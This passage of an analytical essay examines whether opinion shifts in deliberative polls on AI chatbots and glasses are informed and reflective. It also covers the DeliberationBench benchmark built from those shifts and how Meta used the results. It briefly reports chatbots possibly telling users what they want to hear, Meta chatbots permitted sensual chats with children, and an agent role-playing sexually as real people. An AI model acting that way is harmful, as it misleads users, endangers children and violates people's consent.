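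Earlier polls gave mixed results. Fishkin and his collaborator Robert Luskin have argued that the participants who learn most also tend to change their opinions most, but Sanders found no consistent link between knowledge gains and opinion change in the EU-wide poll of 2009. Any link is hard to detect, partly because short quizzes measure an individual's learning badly. Someone who guesses on three questions with four options each could easily score one point higher or lower the second time by luck, and the average gain in 2023 was only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

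A deliberative poll on government use of AI comes closer to an answer. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which participants considered three uses of AI: reallocating refugees, running a welfare-to-work program and deciding on parole. After learning more about these uses, participants were more supportive of them overall. Arnesen and colleagues present this as experimental support for earlier studies in which people who knew more about AI also favored it more.

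Because the experiment had a control group, it is good evidence that the event raised support. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge participants gained raised support, since learning facts was only part of the event. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to give some groups facts that others didn't get.

Learning more about AI doesn't always make people favor it. American participants in the glasses forum scored better on the quiz after the event but were more opposed to always-on capture. What people learn about a particular use probably matters more than how much they learn about AI in general.

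Even a strong link between learning and change would miss people who already knew the subject well and kept their rating after careful thought.

### Telling similar proposals apart

Participants in 2023 turned against chatbots using past conversations without telling the user, but became more favorable to this when users know about it and can delete their history. Both proposals involve the same data and the same promised benefit, so the opposite shifts must have something to do with the safeguards.

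A general change of mood does not easily explain this. Growing enthusiasm for AI or a greater tendency to agree with survey statements would have raised both ratings, and growing suspicion would have lowered both. If participants had moderated their views, the rating of the version with safeguards would have fallen toward 5, but it rose from an already high level. Both shifts remain significant after subtracting the control group's changes, except in Germany.

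The survey included five other pairs of proposals that differ mainly in a condition. For each pair, we can calculate how much more the gap between the two ratings grew among participants than among the controls by subtracting one published difference in differences from the other. For American ratings of the proposals on past conversations, this gives 0.51 − (−0.60) = 1.11.

| Growth of the gap, after subtracting the controls' | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
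|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations: user knows and can delete, or isn't told | +1.72 | +0.79 | +1.48 | +1.11 |
| Humanlike design: user knows, or isn't told | +0.76 | +0.49 | +0.93 | +0.12 |
| Online activity: with permission, or permission not mentioned | +0.38 | +0.23 | +0.03 | +0.27 |
| National perspectives: with or without a human rights condition | +0.60 | +0.12 | +0.36 | +0.55 |
| Local perspectives: with or without a human rights condition | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.59 | +0.35 |
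| Help with human relationships: other person knows, or doesn't | +0.75 | −0.54 | −0.09 | +0.33 |

The gap grew in 22 of the 24 cases. If the event had no effect, we would expect it to grow in about half. The cases aren't independent, because the same people rated all the proposals, and several of the increases are close to zero. Testing each increase would require each person's answers. Still, the gap grew in all four countries for five of the six pairs, which would rarely happen by chance.

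The two pairs about human rights are especially useful because their condition doesn't involve telling users or asking permission. Participants seem to have paid more attention to conditions in general.

The clearest exception is German opinion on help with human relationships, where the gap shrank relative to the controls, mostly because the controls turned against covert help.

### How a simple rule could produce the same pattern

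If the briefing stresses consent, a participant might adopt the rule "fine if the user knows, otherwise not". Applying it in the second survey would raise their ratings of proposals that include notice and lower their ratings of the others. They could do this without considering whether anyone reads such notices or what a user could do after reading one. It may be a good rule, but applying it takes much less thought than judging each case.

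There are some signs that participants did more than this. For past conversations, we can separate the effect of telling users from that of also letting them delete their history. Telling users accounted for nearly all of the growth in the gap in Spain (1.39 of 1.48 points) but almost none in Germany (0.07 of 0.79), where the option to delete accounted for nearly all of it. A single rule about notice wouldn't predict this difference. But these figures combine several uncertain averages, so the difference between the countries could be partly chance.

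Cases where following the rule leads to a bad answer would provide better evidence. One proposal could have the chatbot tell users about its memory on page 40 of the terms of service. Another could let it use past conversations, without telling users, to recognize a medical emergency. People who understand why notice matters should be less impressed by the first proposal and more open to the second. The organizers could add a few such cases to the second survey and leave them out of the briefing, so that participants couldn't rely on remembering the arguments.

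Hewitt and colleagues' study of AI chatbots provides some evidence from people who weren't at the forum. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models, for about ten minutes on average in the main condition. Of the study's 65 proposals, 34 came from the 2023 chatbot forum. Average opinions on those 34 tended to shift in the same directions as they had among the forum's American participants (p = 0.01). There was no clear association with the forum's shifts among people who talked to a chatbot about travel (p = 0.26).

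The people in this study had no group to conform to and hadn't attended Meta's event, but their opinions moved in similar directions. That makes it less likely that the shifts at Meta's event were due only to its briefing or to group pressure. The models could have had their own tendency to favor notice and consent, though, and some may have been trained on the forum's results, since the lab's report came out in April 2024.

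The study also can't show that the forum's shifts were reflective. Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as the standard for judging whether a chatbot's influence is good, so using the chatbots' influence to judge the polls would be circular. They caution, too, that similar changes of opinion can come from different processes.

### Whether the answers fit together

Reflection should make a person's opinions more coherent, but some of the 2023 answers look less coherent at first sight. After the event, 83.2% of Brazilians supported using a person's online activity with permission, and 61.2% wanted chatbots to prioritize standardized responses that don't rely on user data. At least 44% must therefore have supported both, compared with at least 35% before the event. This minimum overlap also rose in the other three countries.

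The two proposals are compatible if responses are standardized by default and users can choose personalization, which is roughly how Chang and colleagues interpret the results. Participants may have had that arrangement in mind, or they may have agreed with two attractive statements without comparing them.

The survey also asked about AI help with relationships in two ways. Participants rated the covert and open versions separately, then placed themselves on a scale between them. In Brazil, participants became more concerned on both measures that the other person should know. In Spain, the scale moved 0.42 points toward requiring this, while the gap between the separate ratings shrank very slightly. In the United States, the gap grew by 0.21 points, but the scale moved 0.29 points away from requiring it. Most of these changes are small enough to be noise, but they don't show opinions becoming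 more consistent.

Researchers have more formal tests. One of them looks at whether preferences are single-peaked, meaning that people can agree on how to line up the options even if they disagree about which is best. Take three designs for AI glasses, lined up by how much control they give the user: always-on capture, asking permission, and user-directed capture. Someone with single-peaked preferences has a favorite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Three people might rank the designs like this:

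| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | User-directed | Asking permission | Always-on |
| Felix | Asking permission | Always-on | User-directed |
| Grace | Always-on | User-directed | Asking permission |

Two of the three prefer user-directed capture to asking permission, two prefer asking permission to always-on capture, and two prefer always-on capture to user-directed capture. Whichever design wins, a majority would prefer another. Such a cycle can't occur if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, but Grace's aren't, because she likes the middle option least.

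Christian List, Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in a 2013 article, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. For several deliberative polls, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a common line. That share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about what to do did not fully explain the increase.

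Preferences that aren't single-peaked can still be reasonable. Grace, for example, may just hate interruptions. A rise in single-peakedness shows that participants increasingly see an issue in the same terms, but they can get those terms from a briefing. On AI glasses, participants could have picked up the line from the order of the proposals.

The Deliberative Reason Index compares people's preferences with the considerations behind them. *Deliberative reason index*, a book chapter on the method, treats reasoning as something a group does together. Each participant rates a list of considerations, such as "recordings could leak", and ranks the policy options. Researchers then take every pair of participants and measure how similar their considerations are and how similar their preferences are, for example with correlations from −1 to 1. The index is higher when the two numbers are close.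 Here are three made-up pairs:

| | Similarity of considerations | Similarity of preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second pair | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Third pair | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

The second pair disagree about almost everything, but their different preferences are consistent with their different concerns. The third pair have the same concerns but want opposite things. One of them may have misunderstood an option, be following a slogan, or care about something that isn't on the list.

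In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues applied the index to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in the vast majority. They conclude that people can readily reason well about politics under the right conditions. A rise in the index is better evidence of reflection than a change in an average, because the index depends on the connection between reasons and preferences. However, a briefing that tied each consideration to a conclusion could also raise the index.

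Nobody has published either measure for the AI forums. The lab could calculate single-peakedness from the ratings it already has, after deciding how to treat ties. It might also be possible to calculate a rough version of the index from the 2023 survey, which asked whether participants agreed with eight statements about chatbots, such as that chatbots replicate biases or help people become more creative. These statements could stand in for considerations, although they are about chatbots in general rather than particular proposals. Either calculation should include the control group, whose answers may also have become more coherent.

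### What participants said

The 2023 report does not quote participants, and both it and CDDRL's summary of the 2024 forum leave participants' arguments to later reports. Chang and colleagues write that some participants grew more confident in their original opinions after reasoning through them, but publish no measure of confidence.

The reports on AI glasses include short quotations that show why reasons are worth collecting, although some of the quotations are identical for both countries. One participant said that whatever the regulations, "individuals are going to use them the way they want to use them". The lab cites this to explain support for letting people decide for themselves in public. But the participant was predicting that rules won't work, which is different from believing that people have a right to decide. Two participants could both rate the proposal 8, one for each reason,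 and then disagree about glasses that switch themselves off where recording is forbidden.

In the discussions, many American participants also wanted companies and governments to set basic privacy protections for private spaces, but the survey had no proposal for this. Only 15.2% supported letting governments decide how people use the glasses in those spaces, and the same share supported letting companies decide. Someone could easily want basic protections without supporting either proposal.

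A few selected quotations can't show how common a reason was. For that, researchers would have to code all the transcripts, noting who gave a reason, who responded to an opposing one and whether those people later changed their ratings. The Discourse Quality Index is an established scheme for such coding. Its scores are hard to interpret on their own because, as Bächtiger and Lindell explain in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, research on deliberation has no agreed threshold for high quality. They use a best-practice case as a benchmark instead.

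Small studies suggest the effort would be worthwhile. Goyal and colleagues cite a study of thirteen groups in which statements backed by reasons led to more opinion change, and another of eight groups in which personal experiences had a significant effect. The questions groups wrote for the experts are another source of evidence. A group that asks whether deleted chats remain in backups has understood more about the proposal than one that asks whether AI is safe. Gelauff and colleagues mention a method for clustering similar questions from different groups within minutes, so even a large forum's questions would be manageable.

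The reasons people give in a discussion aren't always the ones that changed their minds, and some people say nothing. The second survey could therefore ask everyone for the best argument against their own rating. An opponent of always-on glasses who can explain how they might help a blind person has at least understood the other side.

Participants' satisfaction with an event is a poor substitute for this evidence. In the US glasses forum, 87% rated the event as valuable, but how much people like a conversation may have little to do with how it affects them. Hewitt and colleagues found that people rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, although the models had very similar effects on opinions.

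### Whether the changes last

An opinion that disappears within a few weeks was probably not very well grounded. The best-known long-term follow-up was to "America in One Room", a 2019 deliberative poll in which more than 500 registered voters discussed five national issues. Fishkin and his colleagues surveyed them and a control group again about a year later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), they report significant differences between the two groups in how people intended to vote and how they voted. They attribute the differences to greater political engagement among those who had deliberated.

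So a long weekend of discussion can still affect voting and political engagement a year later. But this finding doesn't cover opinions on particular policies, and people can return to their old opinions while staying engaged with politics.

The 2009 EU-wide poll tracked opinions directly, but only until August. By then, participants had kept 0.45 of the 0.78 points they had moved toward climate action, but only about 0.2 points after subtracting the control group's change. Views of immigration, by contrast, kept growing slightly more favorable after the event.

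Neither Meta nor the lab has published a follow-up survey for any of the AI forums, so it is unknown whether the shifts on chatbot memory or always-on glasses lasted even a month.

A follow-up would need the control group too. Even then, if the shifts faded, that wouldn't prove the original judgment was careless. A participant who opposed undisclosed memory in 2023 might have later used a chatbot with memory and found it harmless, which is a good reason to reconsider. The follow-up should therefore repeat the paired proposals and ask for reasons. If ratings changed but people still distinguished between the versions with and without safeguards, and could say why, that would be better evidence of reflection than an unchanged average.

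## Deciding what the shifts can be used for

Even a lasting, well-reasoned opinion doesn't settle how a chatbot should behave. Getting from "participants thought this after deliberating" to "AI should behave this way" takes at least six premises:

1. After the event, most participants supported the proposal.
2. By then, they knew the relevant facts and had heard the main arguments on each side.
3. They supported it because they had weighed those facts and arguments.
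4. Most of the population would also support it after a similar event.
5. On this kind of question, what people would support under those conditions is a good reason to do it.
6. Nothing more important counts against it, such as a serious risk or somebody's rights.

Premise 2 holds only if the final opinion is informed, and premise 3 only if it is reflective. Premise 4 can hold without either condition, because a slanted briefing that changed the participants' opinions would probably change the rest of the country's too.

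Premise 5 depends on why a company would defer to the participants. If it wants to give people what they would like once they know the facts, an informed opinion is enough. If it wants to respect the public's judgment, the opinion must also be reflective, because we wouldn't defer to a jury that heard all the evidence and then tossed a coin.

The cause of a shift matters most when the shift created the majority. In all four countries, most participants in the 2023 chatbot forum wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship both before and after the event, so the event didn't create that majority. But US opposition to the undisclosed use of past conversations passed 50% only after the event, so the claim that most informed Americans oppose this use depends on what changed participants' minds.

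### The case for considered opinion

A company that asks its own experts about chatbot memory gets more considered opinions than an ordinary poll would, but the experts don't resemble the public. Fishkin's method tries to get considered opinions from a group that does resemble the public.

Hewitt and colleagues offer three reasons to trust the result. People who disagree about politics can agree that the process is fair. Participants learn facts and hear considerations they would otherwise miss. And they change their minds mainly because they recognize reasons they endorse, rather than because something outside their own judgment steers them.

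The quiz scores modestly support the second reason. The third reason holds only if the shifts came from reflection, which the forums have not yet shown.

*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) makes the more practical argument that a few people at each company write the rules for AI in private, and that competitive pressure and blind spots lead even well-intentioned companies to make bad decisions. On this view, considered opinion only has to be better than what companies would decide alone.

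### Three objections

**The participants no longer resemble the public.** By the end of the weekend, they have read a briefing, questioned experts and in some cases tried a chatbot for the first time. Making them better informed than the public is the purpose of the event, and it suits a company looking for advice. But a company can't use the results to claim that "the public wants this", or to reassure users who dislike a feature that they would like it after a weekend of study. The public didn't attend, and probably still thinks roughly what the participants thought beforehand.

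Participants in these polls don't set the agenda. One of Meta's guiding questions for the 2024 forum was how AI agents should provide proactive, personalized experiences, not whether they should. Meta then concluded that the public in these regions "supports a vision for personalized AI". Participants could have rejected the individual proposals, so the forum provides some evidence for this conclusion, but the question already assumed much of it.

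Participants could have more say in the questions, although somebody has to choose them and ten strangers can't do everything in three hours. Siu mentions a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft principles for AI. Drafting principles gives people more control than rating a company's proposals, although the company still decides what to do with the draft.

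An informed majority can easily misjudge the consequences of a technology this new, and it can also be unfair to a minority. Chang and colleagues report that before the event, support for using chatbots for romance, for help with human relationships or for any lawful purpose was about 20 to 40 points higher among Americans aged 44 and under than among older participants. These gaps were among the most persistent afterwards. People aged 45 and over made up 53% of the American participants, so a majority against chatbot romance may consist largely of people who never wanted such a relationship themselves.

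Siu's argument partly answers this, because a small team at a company can be wrong and unfair too. But being better than the alternative is only a reason to give considered opinion some weight in the decision. A majority still isn't entitled to override other people's rights, which is why premise 6 is on the list.

### DeliberationBench: using the shifts as a standard

DeliberationBench, the benchmark that Hewitt and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the opinion shifts in deliberative polls rather than the final opinions, which most people cite. A chatbot that changes someone's mind about a wealth tax may have informed or manipulated them, and people will disagree about which opinion is correct. Hewitt and colleagues avoid that dispute by asking whether the chatbot moves people in the same direction as a deliberative poll, which they consider a legitimate process.

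They took that standard from four US polls by the Stanford lab:

| Poll | Participants | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and benefits, 2019 | 523 | 9 |
| Climate and energy, 2021 | 962 | 12 |
| Democratic reform, 2022 | 582 | 8 |
| AI chatbots, 2023 | 393 | 36 |

The first three belong to a series called America in One Room. The paper's summary table counts only 34 proposals from the chatbot forum, but the full list has 36, the number needed to reach the stated total of 65. The table seems to omit two questions that asked people to place themselves between opposing statements. More than half of the benchmark therefore comes from Meta's chatbot forum.

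For the experiment, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person rated the proposals on one of twelve topics, exchanged messages with a chatbot and was then asked for their opinions again. Chance determined three things:

- the topic
- the language model, which was GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1
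- whether the person discussed the topic (75% of people) or travel (25%).

People discussing the topic started with an editable message asking the chatbot to be their discussion partner. Nobody instructed the models to persuade. The travel group served as a control, which matters because just using a chatbot could change someone's opinion of chatbots.

### Measuring agreement with the polls

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average change after the chatbot conversations and compared it with the average change in the original poll. If L is the change after the conversations, P is the change in the poll and i stands for a proposal, the correlation between them is

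$$r = \frac{\sum_i (L_i - \bar{L})(P_i - \bar{P})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (L_i - \bar{L})^2 \, \sum_i (P_i - \bar{P})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages across proposals. It is positive when the proposals that gained most in the poll also tended to gain most after the conversations.

| | America in One Room | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Said the conversation changed their views | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Average size of a person's change, on the 0 to 10 scale | 0.94 | 1.30 |
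| Agreement with the poll after discussing the topic | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| Agreement with the poll after discussing travel | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |

Agreement this strong would be unlikely by chance, but a p-value doesn't measure how close the agreement is. The travel group was also a third the size of the discussion group, so an association was harder to detect in it. Directly testing whether agreement was higher in the discussion group would be more convincing than finding a significant result in one group and not in the other.

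A correlation can also be high when the chatbot and the poll move opinion in opposite directions on some proposals. Suppose a poll changes the ratings of three proposals by −1, 0 and +1, and a chatbot changes them by +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3. The correlation is 1, yet the chatbot slightly raised support for a proposal that lost support in the poll. Counting how often the directions match would reveal this.

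The lack of clear differences between the six models' effects is weak evidence that they influence people equally. On average, about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so only a large difference would have shown up.

The chatbot conversations increased the spread of opinions by about 0.1 points, whereas the polls had reduced it. Averaged across questions, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, though they didn't test this. The increase in spread also did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07).

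### If part of the shift came from the briefing or the group

We can think of a poll's shift on each proposal as a sum:

$$P_i = R_i + B_i + G_i + T_i$$

R is the part due to reflective judgment, B is the part due to any slant in the briefing, G is the part due to group pressure, and T is whatever would have happened anyway, including chance. The benchmark treats all of P as the standard, although the case for it mostly concerns R.

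The chance part of T does the least harm, because random errors weaken the correlation without favoring any model. Hewitt and colleagues similarly note that noise probably leads them to underestimate the agreement. But T can also contain real trends. The benchmark uses before-and-after changes, so its standard for undisclosed memory includes the part of the American fall that also occurred in the control group. Using the difference in differences would fix this, but few American effects are clear once the control group's changes are subtracted.

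Group pressure probably matters less for the average opinion than for the spread of opinions, since randomly formed groups will often push their members in different directions. The exception is when the same argument prevails in every group because it is easy to make. If some of the convergence in the polls was conformity, not reproducing that part isn't a flaw in a chatbot.

A slanted briefing is the most serious problem. If the briefing favored notifying users and the models lean the same way, the benchmark will count the shared bias as good influence, and a model without the bias will score worse. A fair briefing wouldn't cause this problem, even if it produced the entire shift.

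Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into a briefing and that no process is free of bias. They advise against training models to match the benchmark and recommend investigating large disagreements individually, especially those that benefit the company that made the model. Agreement deserves the same scrutiny, because Meta sponsored the source of more than half the proposals and also makes Llama 4 Scout, one of the models tested. The agreement on the America in One Room proposals is reassuring because those polls weren't about a chatbot company's products.

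The benchmark will also become outdated. Hewitt and colleagues excluded subjects such as immigration because relevant information had changed since the last poll. Chatbots, as people knew them in October 2023, seem no safer a choice of subject.

### What Meta says it did with the results

In April 2024, Meta (2024) said only that its teams had been reviewing the chatbot findings because they could help plan future work. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised, when it announced the next forum's results, that Meta would disclose more on the Transparency Center website about how it acts on results. Meta updated the pages below in March 2026.

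| Forum | What Meta reports | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, 2022 | The forum "played a direct role" in adding mute assist, a speech-detection tool, to its Horizon platform | A named product change |
| Chatbots, 2023 | The results guided transparency features such as user notifications | A type of feature, with no product or date |
| Chatbots, 2023 | The results helped a team choose a more neutral default experience for AI agents | A design decision, with no product or date |
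| Chatbots, 2023 | The results informed its strategy on memory and personalization | A general statement |
| Agents, 2024 | The findings offer a helpful perspective on attitudes | A general statement |
| Agents, 2025 | The results highlight the importance of understanding the public's view | A general statement |

The only named product change is from the forum on virtual reality. For the AI forums, Meta's claims about notifications and the neutral default are the closest thing to evidence of influence, and both are plausible. But many companies would have added notifications anyway, and Meta doesn't describe what it had planned before the forum, so we can't tell whether the results changed a decision or supported one it had already made.

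Meta warns that the forums address long-term questions, so the results may take time to affect products. It designed the 2023 forum to give "direction at the foundational level". That aim is reasonable, but almost any later product could count as following such direction.

### A test: friendly companionship

A better test of influence is how Meta treated a clear finding that could have gone against its interests. For example, roughly three-quarters of participants in each country favored limiting chatbots to friendly companionship and ruling out romance. Meta's page about the forum doesn't mention this finding.

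In April 2025, a Wall Street Journal investigation reported that Meta allowed its AI personas to engage in "romantic role-play" (republished by Mint as *Meta’s ‘digital companions’ will talk sex with users*). People familiar with the decision said the company had exempted such role-play from its ban on explicit content. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions, according to Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations*.

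That August, Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal chatbot standards. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that the standards, which Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved, permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called those passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would cut off teenagers' access to AI characters until a revised version was ready, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*.

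For adults, Meta has kept moving away from the majority's view. In September 2026 it launched Muse, a personal agent that allows sexual conversations. According to Infobae's *IA Muse de Meta aceptó un juego de roles inapropiado* (2026), Meta says that Muse is for people over 18, who can choose to have adult conversations in private, and that it doesn't block legal adult behavior. A spokesperson also cited Muse's internal instructions to respect the intensity the user chooses.

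On this question, the forum didn't determine what Meta built, though a company could reject this one finding and still follow others. Meta could also defend its decision on Muse, since a majority's preferences arguably shouldn't count for much when it comes to adults' private conversations. That defense doesn't extend to the rules for children. The forum's participants were all adults and the proposal didn't mention age, but nothing in the results supported looser rules for children, and protecting them shouldn't depend on a poll.

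Meta could even find some support for Muse in another proposal from the same survey, that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they desire "within legal bounds". After the event, 41.8% of Americans supported this and 37.4% opposed it. In Brazil, 63.7% supported it and 78.2% supported the limit to friendly companionship, so at least 41.9% supported both. Perhaps these people wanted friendly companionship as the default and freedom for adults who ask for something else. The survey didn't include that combination, so each side can cite the proposal it prefers.

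The survey also left out an issue that turned out to matter, which is whether people consent to being imitated by a chatbot. Its proposals covered only what users should be able to do and what they should know. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) reports that Muse engaged in sexual role-play as real people, including an adult performer who was testing it by posing as one of her own fans.

After Meta's internal rules leaked, Siu wrote an article arguing that the public should help companies write such rules. Participants had already given their opinion on romance nearly two years earlier, but Meta had no obligation to respond. Siu herself writes that voluntary experiments "aren't enough". A modest improvement would be for Meta to commit in advance to saying whether it accepts each major finding and, if not, why.

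### Which uses the evidence can bear

| Use | What it requires | Is the present evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting concerns | Some participants have a concern that the company should examine | Yes |
| Choosing a default that users can change | An informed majority, preferably both before and after the event | Yes, for large and stable majorities |
| Judging how language models influence users | Shifts that come from reflection, measured against a control group | Only as a reason to investigate further |
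| Claiming a public mandate | All six premises | No |

A concern can be worth acting on even if few people share it. If one participant says that always-on glasses would record a medical appointment, the company should check whether that is true, regardless of how many others agree.

A default needs stronger evidence when a mistake would be harder to undo. Letting users view and delete their chat history is a safe choice, since it was popular from the start and anyone can ignore it. Limiting chatbots to friendly companionship is also a reasonable default. A ban that applies to every adult would need a stronger justification than the same percentages, because people who disagree couldn't opt out.

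A company can accurately say that most participants supported a proposal after hearing arguments on both sides. To say that the public has authorized the proposal, the company would need evidence that the participants' judgment was reflective and that the rest of the population would share it. It would also need reason to think that the public had given the authority to decide to a sample of volunteers answering the company's questions.
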